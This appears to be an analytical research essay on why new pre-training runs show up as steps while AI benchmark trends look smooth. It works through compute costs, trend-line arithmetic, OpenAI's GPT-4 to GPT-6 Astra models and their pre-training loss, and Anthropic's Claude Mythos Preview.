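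A more basic objection is that better software may not multiply every run's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the larger run gained more from the same invention. Some of what analysts record as software progress may therefore come from using old ideas at a larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the constant multiplier for this reason and describes an extreme case in which new algorithms stop helping once training compute stops growing.

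If all software progress worked that way, growth in physical compute would determine how fast the whole trend moves, so G would equal g and the formula would reduce to ln k / ln g − t. Ten times the compute after half a year would give a lead of one year, and 100 times the compute after a year would give a lead of slightly more than two.

These figures are better treated as upper limits. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Grok 4 used hundreds of millions of times more, so applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain if software helped only through larger runs. Better data is a more plausible explanation.

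### Gains differ between tasks

Extra pre-training raises some scores more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already came close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but fell well short on hard mathematics problems and on following detailed instructions. The best mathematics scores at a given level of pre-training compute also kept rising from one period to the next, while scores on four of the other five benchmarks were fairly stable. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements in method over their study period were worth 7.5 times the compute on MMLU-Pro and 11 times on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

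More pre-training can also help some benchmarks more than others within a single run. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and web search. Its developers tested 54 snapshots of the base model, taken between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion tokens of training. The benefit of further broad pre-training became increasingly uneven across benchmarks, so they switched to a mixture of data aimed at particular skills.

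The size of a jump therefore depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Better post-training can quickly raise an old base model's mathematics scores, but a jump on tests of broad knowledge is stronger evidence of a new pre-training run.

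## Why pre-training advances in steps while benchmark trends look smooth

OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 in under a year. Only GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a fully retrained base model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. Before that, the last new base model was GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that, as of November 2025, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024, evidently leaving out GPT-4.5. On that count, almost two years passed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, and much of the progress in between came from post-training.

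### The cost and timing of a run

OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, at its Stargate site in Texas. It was the company's largest training run so far, according to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that the run took 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The cost estimate multiplies the number of chips by the hours and by a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so it leaves out staff and earlier experiments.

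Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, before reasoning models arrived, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In its illustrative budget, pre-training costs $200 million and post-training $2 million. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, but with the new reasoning techniques it was at least as useful to triple post-training, for another $4 million. Epoch estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by roughly ten times, so $22 million could buy the performance that had cost $202 million in total. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

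A developer facing those prices would improve an existing base model several times before paying for a new one. But post-training doesn't stay cheap. If it starts at a hundredth of the pre-training budget, tripling it adds 2% to the total training budget. Two tenfold increases would make the two budgets equal, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could manage a tenfold increase every four months. Tripling post-training would then double the total, making a new base model a serious alternative use of the money.

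A developer also fixes most of the training recipe before a run begins, so methods discovered during a long run have to wait for the next one. For this reason, Greenblatt (2025), in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*, expects faster algorithmic progress to favour shorter runs. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a four-month-old recipe needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the newest one to get the same result. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, the older recipe needs more than twice as much.

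Ideas therefore accumulate between base models. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz quotes Brockman as saying that the base model codenamed Spud, later released as GPT-5.5, contained "maybe two years worth of research". A new base model can use the better methods developed since the last one as well as more compute, and both make the step larger.

Hardware also arrives in blocks. Chips constantly exchange results during pre-training, so developers prefer to put them on one site, or on a few sites with very fast connections. The largest possible run grows when a new site opens, and sites take years to arrange. Patel and colleagues report that Google often needs up to three years to go from first talks to a signed agreement with a new data-centre supplier. They also report that Anthropic ordered a million of Google's AI chips, with 400,000 in the first phase.

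New chip generations have a similar effect. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, and these are a generation newer than the H100s that many developers used in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next run to use 400,000 GPUs, which Infobae notes could fill the whole Texas site. With the same chips and the same length of run, that would be four times Astra's compute, or a little less than one year of growth at the industry's usual rate. Because hardware arrives in large, infrequent batches, a developer may wait a long time and then take a large step.

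### Running the model afterwards

A developer also has to be able to run a new base model for its customers. All the parameters must be in fast memory, including the ones that a given token doesn't use. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes, but a standard server with eight H100 chips has only 640 gigabytes of memory. The developer can spread the model over several servers, but the connections between servers are slower than those inside them, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 newer chips and has more than 13,000 gigabytes of memory. That leaves room for a much larger model and for the working memory that each conversation needs.

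Memory limits post-training as well. Reinforcement learning requires the model to write an enormous number of attempts, so a model that is expensive to run is also expensive to improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) says the company designed the model for GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems and used them for training and serving. It also says that larger models are often slower to serve, but that GPT-5.5 generates tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4. If a developer finishes pre-training a large model before it has enough of these systems, the model may reach customers late or with little post-training.

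Even when there is enough memory, customers may prefer a smaller model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports that in December 2024 Anthropic charged $75 for a million tokens of output from Claude 3 Opus, $15 from the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sonnet was newer than Opus and beat it on several benchmarks. Google's mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro likewise performed about as well as its older large model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A new large model has to beat the developer's own cheaper models by enough to justify the difference in price.

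Prices rose again with OpenAI's new base models. GPT-5.5 launched at $30 per million output tokens, more than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at $50. Larger models would explain the increase, but price is only a rough guide to size because it also depends on hardware, demand and profit margins.

A large model can be worth training even if the developer never sells it, because it can generate training examples for a smaller model or grade the smaller model's answers during reinforcement learning. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus and, instead of releasing it, used it in this way to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI was not fully persuaded, because Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the leading developers were disappointed with their recent large runs, and OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription suggested that some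 customers would pay for a dramatically better model. Both accounts could be true, since a model can be too modest an improvement to sell at a high price and still be useful for training a smaller one.

If the claim is right, the public chart never showed the large model's own score, and its benefits appeared in a cheaper model, mixed with other improvements. This makes progress look smoother and training compute harder to count. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used for a large model should count towards a smaller one that learned from its output.

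### A worked example

To see how these steps affect a trend line, suppose post-training raises a company's scores by 8 points a year, and every two years a new base model adds another 8 points at once. The first new base model arrives at the end of year 1, and the company releases models often enough that every change appears on the chart.

| Time | Start | Year 1, before step | Year 1, after step | Year 2 | Year 3, before step | Year 3, after step | Year 4 |
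|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 140 | 148 |
| Long-run line | 100 | 112 | 112 | 124 | 136 | 136 | 148 |
| Gap above line | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

A forecaster who fits a line to the scores between the two steps measures only the gains from post-training, which are 8 points a year. The line reaches 132 at the end of year 3. The new model scores 140, which is 8 points above the line, or one year ahead of it.

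Over many steps, the fitted slope is 12 points a year, including an average of 4 from the base models. Scores drift to 4 points below this line before each step and land 4 points above it afterwards, which moves the model from four months behind the trend to four months ahead. The same base model appears to have a lead three times as large on the shorter chart.

The next table shows what happens in between. Each line covers a whole number of two-year cycles and ends just before a new base model appears.

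| Years of data in the fit | Steps inside the fit | Slope (points a year) | New model's gap above trend | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 points | 12 months |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 6 points | 6.5 months |
| 6 | 2 | 11.6 | 5.3 points | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 4 | 11.8 | 4.8 points | 4.9 months |
| Very many | Very many | 12 | 4 points | 4 months |

Most of the correction comes from including the first change of base model in the trend line, which reduces the next change's apparent lead from a year to about half a year. Because the size of a jump depends partly on whether the fit includes earlier changes, a claimed lead is hard to interpret without knowing which models in the fit had new base models, and developers often keep that secret.

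Including a step can also make the slope too high. If a two-year fit has a step exactly in the middle, its slope is 14 points a year. The company would then seem to slow down over the following year, even though post-training would still be adding 8 points a year. With a four-year fit, the slope is always between 11 and 12.5, wherever the steps fall.

Real steps are less regular than these. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after a wait of almost two years, then released Astra less than five months later. Two new base models in quick succession can lift scores well above even a long-run trend line, and a long wait can leave them well below it.

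### One company's chart and the industry's

Now suppose three companies follow this two-year cycle, but eight months apart. The company with the newest base model always holds the record. The next company is 5.3 points behind the leader just before it releases its own new base model. That model scores 8 points higher than its predecessor but beats the industry record by only 2.7. The industry line still rises 12 points a year, and the best score stays within about 1.3 points of that line, or 40 days of progress.

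The models behind Epoch AI's reasoning line, also from three companies, differ from it by up to about 2.2 points. Real steps vary in size and timing, so it is unsurprising that this figure falls between 1.3 points and the 4 points for a single company.

The size of a company's jump on an industry chart also depends on how far it was behind the record. A company that starts 10 points below the record and gains 8 doesn't set a new one, so a chart of record-setting models leaves out its best model yet. If it starts 5 points below, the same gain puts it 3 points above the old record. The company's own chart shows an 8-point rise in both cases.

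Release schedules can also distort the industry line. A burst of releases puts many points close together, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI tested for this by preparing its data in four ways: record-setting models; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and a daily series that rose gradually from one record to the next. Its main conclusions held for all four.

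Whether Claude Mythos Preview appears to be above the trend depends on the chart. Todd reports that outside analysts put the model roughly on the industry's ECI trend, although on Anthropic's own chart it appeared to make six months of progress in two. He suspects the two indexes emphasise different skills. A reader replied that both charts use Anthropic's scores for the model, and that the outside version converts them to the public scale for comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. If so, much of the difference comes from the comparison group. Todd also notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may only have caught up. The conversion is uncertain, and he was told that its estimate of about 161 was probably slightly too high.

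The same distinction applies to compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, but it could still be an unusually large increase for Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell without reliable compute estimates for the company's earlier models.

### When post-training carries the trend

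Benchmark scores can also keep rising smoothly for years with little contribution from pre-training. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, which compounds to more than fiftyfold. The models trained with the most compute were often not the most capable.

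Greenblatt attributes most of the progress in the two years to May 2025 to better algorithms. OpenAI said it used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and Greenblatt thinks the base model improved only a little between them. He describes progress in this period as bumpy, since developers were moving from one source of gains to another, yet METR's time horizons rose surprisingly smoothly. He thinks this is because different improvements tend to average out, as they do in other industries. Competition probably helps too, because a developer that gets poor returns from one method will move its compute to another.

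Progress sped up on only some benchmarks, and the pattern fits this account. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. This evidence is limited because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

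In the worked example, suppose post-training speeds up to 12 points a year and the company keeps the same base model for four years. The chart still shows a straight line with a slope of 12 points a year. If a new base model then adds 8 points, it lands 8 points above the line, a lead of eight months. With regular steps, the same improvement gave a lead of four months, half the apparent jump, because 4 of the 8 points only brought the model up to the line.

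This assumes that post-training works as well on the new base model as on the old one, which is not guaranteed. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's post-training methods were probably not ready for a model as large as GPT-4.5, because testing them at that size takes more time and compute, and good training tasks were scarce. A new base model may therefore score below its potential at first. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the first release built on Spud would be an early version and that much more of each kind of training would follow. Some of the benefit then arrives over several later releases, and the chart shows a smaller jump followed by a steeper climb.

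Post-training might also slow down just as the new base model arrives. Epoch expected the rapid growth of post-training to last little more than a year beyond September 2025, because it would soon take up a large share of the training budget. If post-training in the example slows from 12 points a year to 8, the new model still starts eight months ahead, but the company's scores return to the old line after two years. Greenblatt raises the possibility that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. If so, its gains would run out sooner on an old base model, and developers would need a new one just to keep the trend going.

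## Large runs that did and did not stand out: GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's 2026 models

Three OpenAI cases help test whether a bigger pre-training run lifts a model above the trend. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals in March 2023. GPT-4.5 came two years later and used roughly ten times as much compute, but many people found it disappointing. In 2026 OpenAI's pre-training loss fell steeply, yet its models stayed close to the benchmark trend line.

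### GPT-4

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute. Leaked data suggest that it was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. An A100 can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and large runs typically achieve around a third of that, so the total comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4 used almost 70 times as much compute. How much more it used than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-3.5's compute.

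GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI. On the day GPT-4 was released, Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models was at 123.0 and rising by a little over 6 points a year, so the model was 3.2 points, or six months, ahead of the trend.

Nobody could have drawn that line in March 2023, because GPT-4 is its first point. Including GPT-4 in the fit also pulls the line up towards it, which makes its lead look smaller. A line fitted only to the nine later record-setters rises almost 11 points a year, and extending it back to March 2023 gives a value of about 116. GPT-4 scored ten points above that, which put it 11 months ahead. This estimate is rough because the extension crosses almost a year with no data, but it suggests that six months is too low an estimate of GPT-4's lead.

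GPT-4 also kept first place on the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at just over three months, and that the median since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. GPT-4's long stay and its 11-month lead both depend on when other companies caught up, so the stay is not independent evidence of the lead. Competition was weaker then. Google's PaLM 2-L, released two months after GPT-4, scored 114.7, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023. At today's rate of 14 points a year, the industry would make up a ten-point lead in less than nine months.

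All of this depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 121.9, below the trend line. Either the update made the model worse on these benchmarks or the scores from that period are noisy.

It is less clear that an unusually large increase in compute produced the lead. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, about 2.8 years before GPT-4, and compute growing 4.5-fold a year would have grown 67-fold in that time. GPT-4's increase over GPT-3 was about the same, so the formula for years above trend predicts that GPT-4 would be almost no further above trend than GPT-3 was. But GPT-3 was itself an exceptionally large run for its date, and GPT-4 may have kept that advantage. GPT-4's compute was in line with long-run growth but far more than most other developers had yet put into a released model.

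### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Outside estimates usually put its pre-training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, higher than any earlier non-reasoning model. That was 2.1 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, or about four months ahead of it.

Customers could also choose reasoning models by then, and these scored higher.

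| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 141.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 |

The reasoning line stood at 143.8 that day, so GPT-4.5 was 6.2 points, or more than five months, behind it, though four months ahead of another trend. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI's much cheaper GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5's score almost exactly.

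Many people concluded that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", and that OpenAI saw this as a disaster. But GPT-4.5 was 3.3 points ahead of that model across all the benchmarks in the ECI.

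The scores give some support to the idea that returns were weak, but they don't establish it. In Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute added about 9 ECI points on average. At that rate, and assuming software became 2.2 times as efficient each year, GPT-4.5 had nearly 50 times GPT-4's effective compute and should have gained about 15 points, but it gained 11.4. However, the uncertainty in GPT-4's score is larger than that shortfall, and GPT-4.5's gain over the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 15.7 points.

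Two pairs of Chinese models indicate how much reasoning training added to scores at the time, because the models in each pair share a base model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, and the "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, updated in July 2025, scored 5.7 points more than the ordinary version released the same day. Adding either amount to GPT-4.5's score gives between 143.4 and 144.2, which is almost exactly on the reasoning line and above every model in the table. If OpenAI's methods had worked as well on such a large model, a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 might therefore have set a record, but it would still have been on trend.

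That leaves the question of why a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would only reach the trend. The most likely reason is the time that had passed. In just under two years, compute growing 4.5-fold a year multiplies by 19, so a tenfold step was only about half of what the trend required. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the formula gives

(ln 10 − 1.96 × ln 4.5) / ln 10 ≈ −0.28 years

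or about three and a half months below trend. GPT-4 had started six months above the non-reasoning line, so GPT-4.5 should have landed two and a half months above it. The actual figure was four. Given the error bars on both scores, so close a match is partly luck, but GPT-4.5 did about as well as a run of its size and date should have done.

People had expected more because earlier steps were larger. Transformer describes previous GPT generations as roughly 100 times the size of their predecessors. Josh You estimated that repeating that step after GPT-4 would have taken about 800,000 H100 chips running for months, counting each H100 as about three A100s. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, which it also needed for serving customers and running experiments. A hundredfold step every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers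 unrealistic. A step every three years requires it to grow about fivefold a year, which he thinks might be feasible.

GPT-5, OpenAI's next major release, seemed to confirm that pre-training mattered less than before. It came out less than six months after GPT-4.5, used less pre-training compute and scored 12.4 points higher. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 made dramatic gains over GPT-4 on the leading benchmarks of the day, as GPT-4 had over GPT-3. GPT-4's gains came with a much larger pre-training run, while GPT-5's came mostly from post-training and longer reasoning.

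### OpenAI's pre-training loss, 2022 to 2026

Benchmarks measure finished products, so they can't separate the base model's contribution from that of everything done after pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart that measures base models more directly. It shows the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from its internal codebase that the company keeps out of training.

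GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The latest models are below 0.8, and Pachocki describes one with a loss of about 0.76. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

Progress between those points was very uneven. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the chart, though they came out almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. He says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, in early 2026, and calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Another gap separates GPT-6.2 from an internal model. Microsoft provides an approximate value for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. It measured its own MAI-2 Base at 0.819 on the same test set and put it in the same range as Sol's base model.

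The table compares these changes with the ECI. For GPT-3.5 it uses the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113.

| Models compared | Time between releases | Change in loss | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | – | −0.08 | +13 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 33 months | Small | +27 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 14 months | Small | +21 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 months | Roughly −0.1 | +8 |

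The base models of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at predicting OpenAI's code, but the finished GPT-5.5 scored 21 points more, or about a year and a half of progress at the current rate. Nearly all of that gain must have come from post-training, longer reasoning or abilities that loss on that code doesn't measure. The similar losses also weaken the case that GPT-4.5's pre-training failed, because OpenAI's base models took more than a year to improve much on its loss, although GPT-5.5 may have reached the same loss with a cheaper model.

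Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The faster growth in the ECI that Epoch AI found from 2024 therefore happened while OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing. Pachocki writes that automated research by AI played a smaller part, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. This explanation is consistent with ideas and hardware accumulating between large runs, but it comes only from OpenAI, which has not published the compute behind each point on the chart.

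Pachocki thinks the loss matters because new abilities have appeared as it fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he says groundbreaking results began once it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but argues that post-training and reasoning were improving while the loss fell, so the timing doesn't show that the lower loss caused the results.

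### How far to trust the loss figures

The size of the 2026 improvement depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which OpenAI does not know. As the loss approaches this minimum, equal improvements in the model reduce the loss by less and less.

The table shows how much this matters by applying the Chinchilla scaling law, with its exponent of −0.15, to a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 under three possible floors.

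| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 37% | 20-fold |
| 0.65 | 58% | 270-fold |

The exponent comes from a different collection of text and may be different for code, so the last column is only illustrative. Still, the same two readings could result from a modest improvement or an enormous one. The floor can't be zero in practice, so the threefold figure is too low if the exponent is right.

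Testing on code is also a problem because a model trained on a larger share of code will usually predict it better, even if the model has improved less at other things. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. If the company added much more code to its training data in 2026, the chart would overstate the general improvement.

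The age of the test code could have a similar effect. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot of company code. A recent snapshot would contain programming libraries and habits that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Newer models would then have an advantage simply because their training data are more recent.

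The series may also have a break in the middle. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one divides it into 900. If an old model and a new model predict the whole file equally well and the old model has a loss of 0.91, the new model will have a loss of about 1.01. A new model that also scored 0.91 would have a total loss on the file about 10% lower than the old model's.

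An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore make the long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests that companies may need to report loss per byte of text instead, since the size of a byte doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI risks, worries that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same code and much of the random variation cancels out. Unrepresentative code would be a bigger problem, because adding more of the same code would not help.

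Microsoft trained MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's tokenizer and ran it on OpenAI's test set, so its loss can be compared with Sol's. The two losses are close, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's scores improved only because the company's own code had leaked into its training data. More code or more recent data in training could still have contributed, because Microsoft may have made the same changes.

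Even a perfectly measured loss would leave out much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI points out that written-out reasoning greatly improves a model's answers but does not lower the base model's loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. These are good reasons not to substitute the loss for benchmarks, but excluding reasoning makes the loss more useful for deciding whether pre-training has improved.

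### The 2026 models on the benchmark trend

If pre-training improved as much in 2026 as the loss suggests, we might expect OpenAI's models to rise above the benchmark trend. The table compares its leading models with Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line | Gap | Time ahead (+) or behind (−) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 | Less than a week |
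| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 | −3 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 | +1 week |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 | +6 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | −2.1 | −8 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | +0.7 | +3 weeks |

None of them is more than two months from the line. Astra's small lead may not be real, because its score comes from later data, in which Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points instead of 161.1. If Astra's score rose by the same amount, it would have been about 165 in the older data, almost exactly on trend.

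GPT-5.5 is the strongest candidate for a visible step because its base model was fully retrained. The Pro version gained 3.2 points on GPT-5.4 Pro in seven weeks, when the trend predicted 1.9. The standard version gained only 2.2 and was still 1.5 points below the trend line. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 scored 60 at launch, against 57 for its nearest rivals, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). That was a clear record but only a small departure from the trend, which produces new records every few weeks.

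GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse in the table partly because most of the earlier entries are Pro versions, which use more computation per answer. The standard GPT-5.5, a closer match, was also below the line. Still, in the seven months between GPT-5.2 and Sol, OpenAI's standard models gained 8 points, almost exactly what the trend predicted, even though the loss fell by about as much as it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

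Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run at the time, but its results relative to Sol varied by index. It scored four points more than Sol on the ECI, about twice what the trend would add in the eight weeks between them. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tied at 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On the firm's index of coding agents, Astra scored only two points more than Sol but used about a third as many tokens.

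The lower token use suggests that one benefit of a better base model could be reaching the same answer with less written-out working, and therefore less computation. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, so the coding tasks cost about the same on both models, but Astra completed them in far fewer steps. Benchmark trend lines don't show this kind of progress because they record only the score.

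Existing tests may also be too easy to measure some of Astra's gains. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Even a much better model could barely score higher on these, so the ECI has fewer informative benchmarks for estimating Astra's capability.

The same pattern continued with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Hong notes that it and Claude Fable 5.2 lead the ECI, but new records are expected when the trend is rising, and the trend line had already reached 168 by the middle of the month. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index at its maximum setting, but that the top models are tied at 62 when Fable runs at a more reasonable one. In most of the graphs OpenAI published, its models' best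 scores are similar to those of Anthropic's, though OpenAI's models reach a given score at much lower cost. Mowshowitz also found that most user feedback on Astra was negative, because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. Better post-training might fix that without changing the base model.

Loss could fall steeply while benchmark scores stayed on trend if post-training now contributes less than it did in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI kept up with the reasoning line for more than a year with little improvement in its pre-training loss. If post-training gains had continued at the same rate, better base models should have pushed the company's scores above the line. They did not, so the new base models may have only made up for smaller gains from post-training. The loss may also exaggerate the improvement, or post-training may not yet have brought out everything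 the new base models can do. OpenAI credits Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot yet choose between these explanations.

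## Claude Mythos Preview: how far above trend, and why

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because its staff had found that the model could discover and exploit serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company offered it only to selected partners, who use it to secure important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Few outsiders could test the model, and estimates of its lead over the trend vary widely.

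| Skills measured | Trend used for comparison | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| General, on Anthropic's AECI | Earlier Claude models | 5 months |
| General, on a reconstructed public ECI | Earlier Claude models | 4 to 5 months |
| General, on a reconstructed public ECI | Record-setters from all companies | 1 to 2 months |
| Cybersecurity, mostly writing exploits | Models from all companies | 7 months |
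| Cybersecurity, on older tests | Models from all companies | Under 1 month |
| Software engineering, on SWE-bench Pro | Models from all companies | 3 months |
| Expert-level questions, on Humanity's Last Exam | Models from all companies | 1 month |

### Anthropic's index

The AECI applies Epoch AI's statistical method to a different set of scores. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the data cover about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal to Anthropic. Only a few shared benchmarks and models connect the internal scores to the public ones. For its trend line, Anthropic uses each Claude model's best configuration and leaves out any model that scored lower than an earlier one.

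The index scores formed a nearly straight line up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. The 5.8-point figure comes from the slightly later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and is measured against a line fitted to eight earlier models. Anthropic checked whether the jump was an artefact by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models to see if the change in slope stayed fairly stable. It also rebuilt the index as it would have stood on each earlier release date, in case every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears.

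*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that, in the April chart, Anthropic mistakenly gave the fixed score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. The mistake shifted or stretched every score in the same way, so it didn't change the lead in months, but it makes the April scores harder to compare with public ones.

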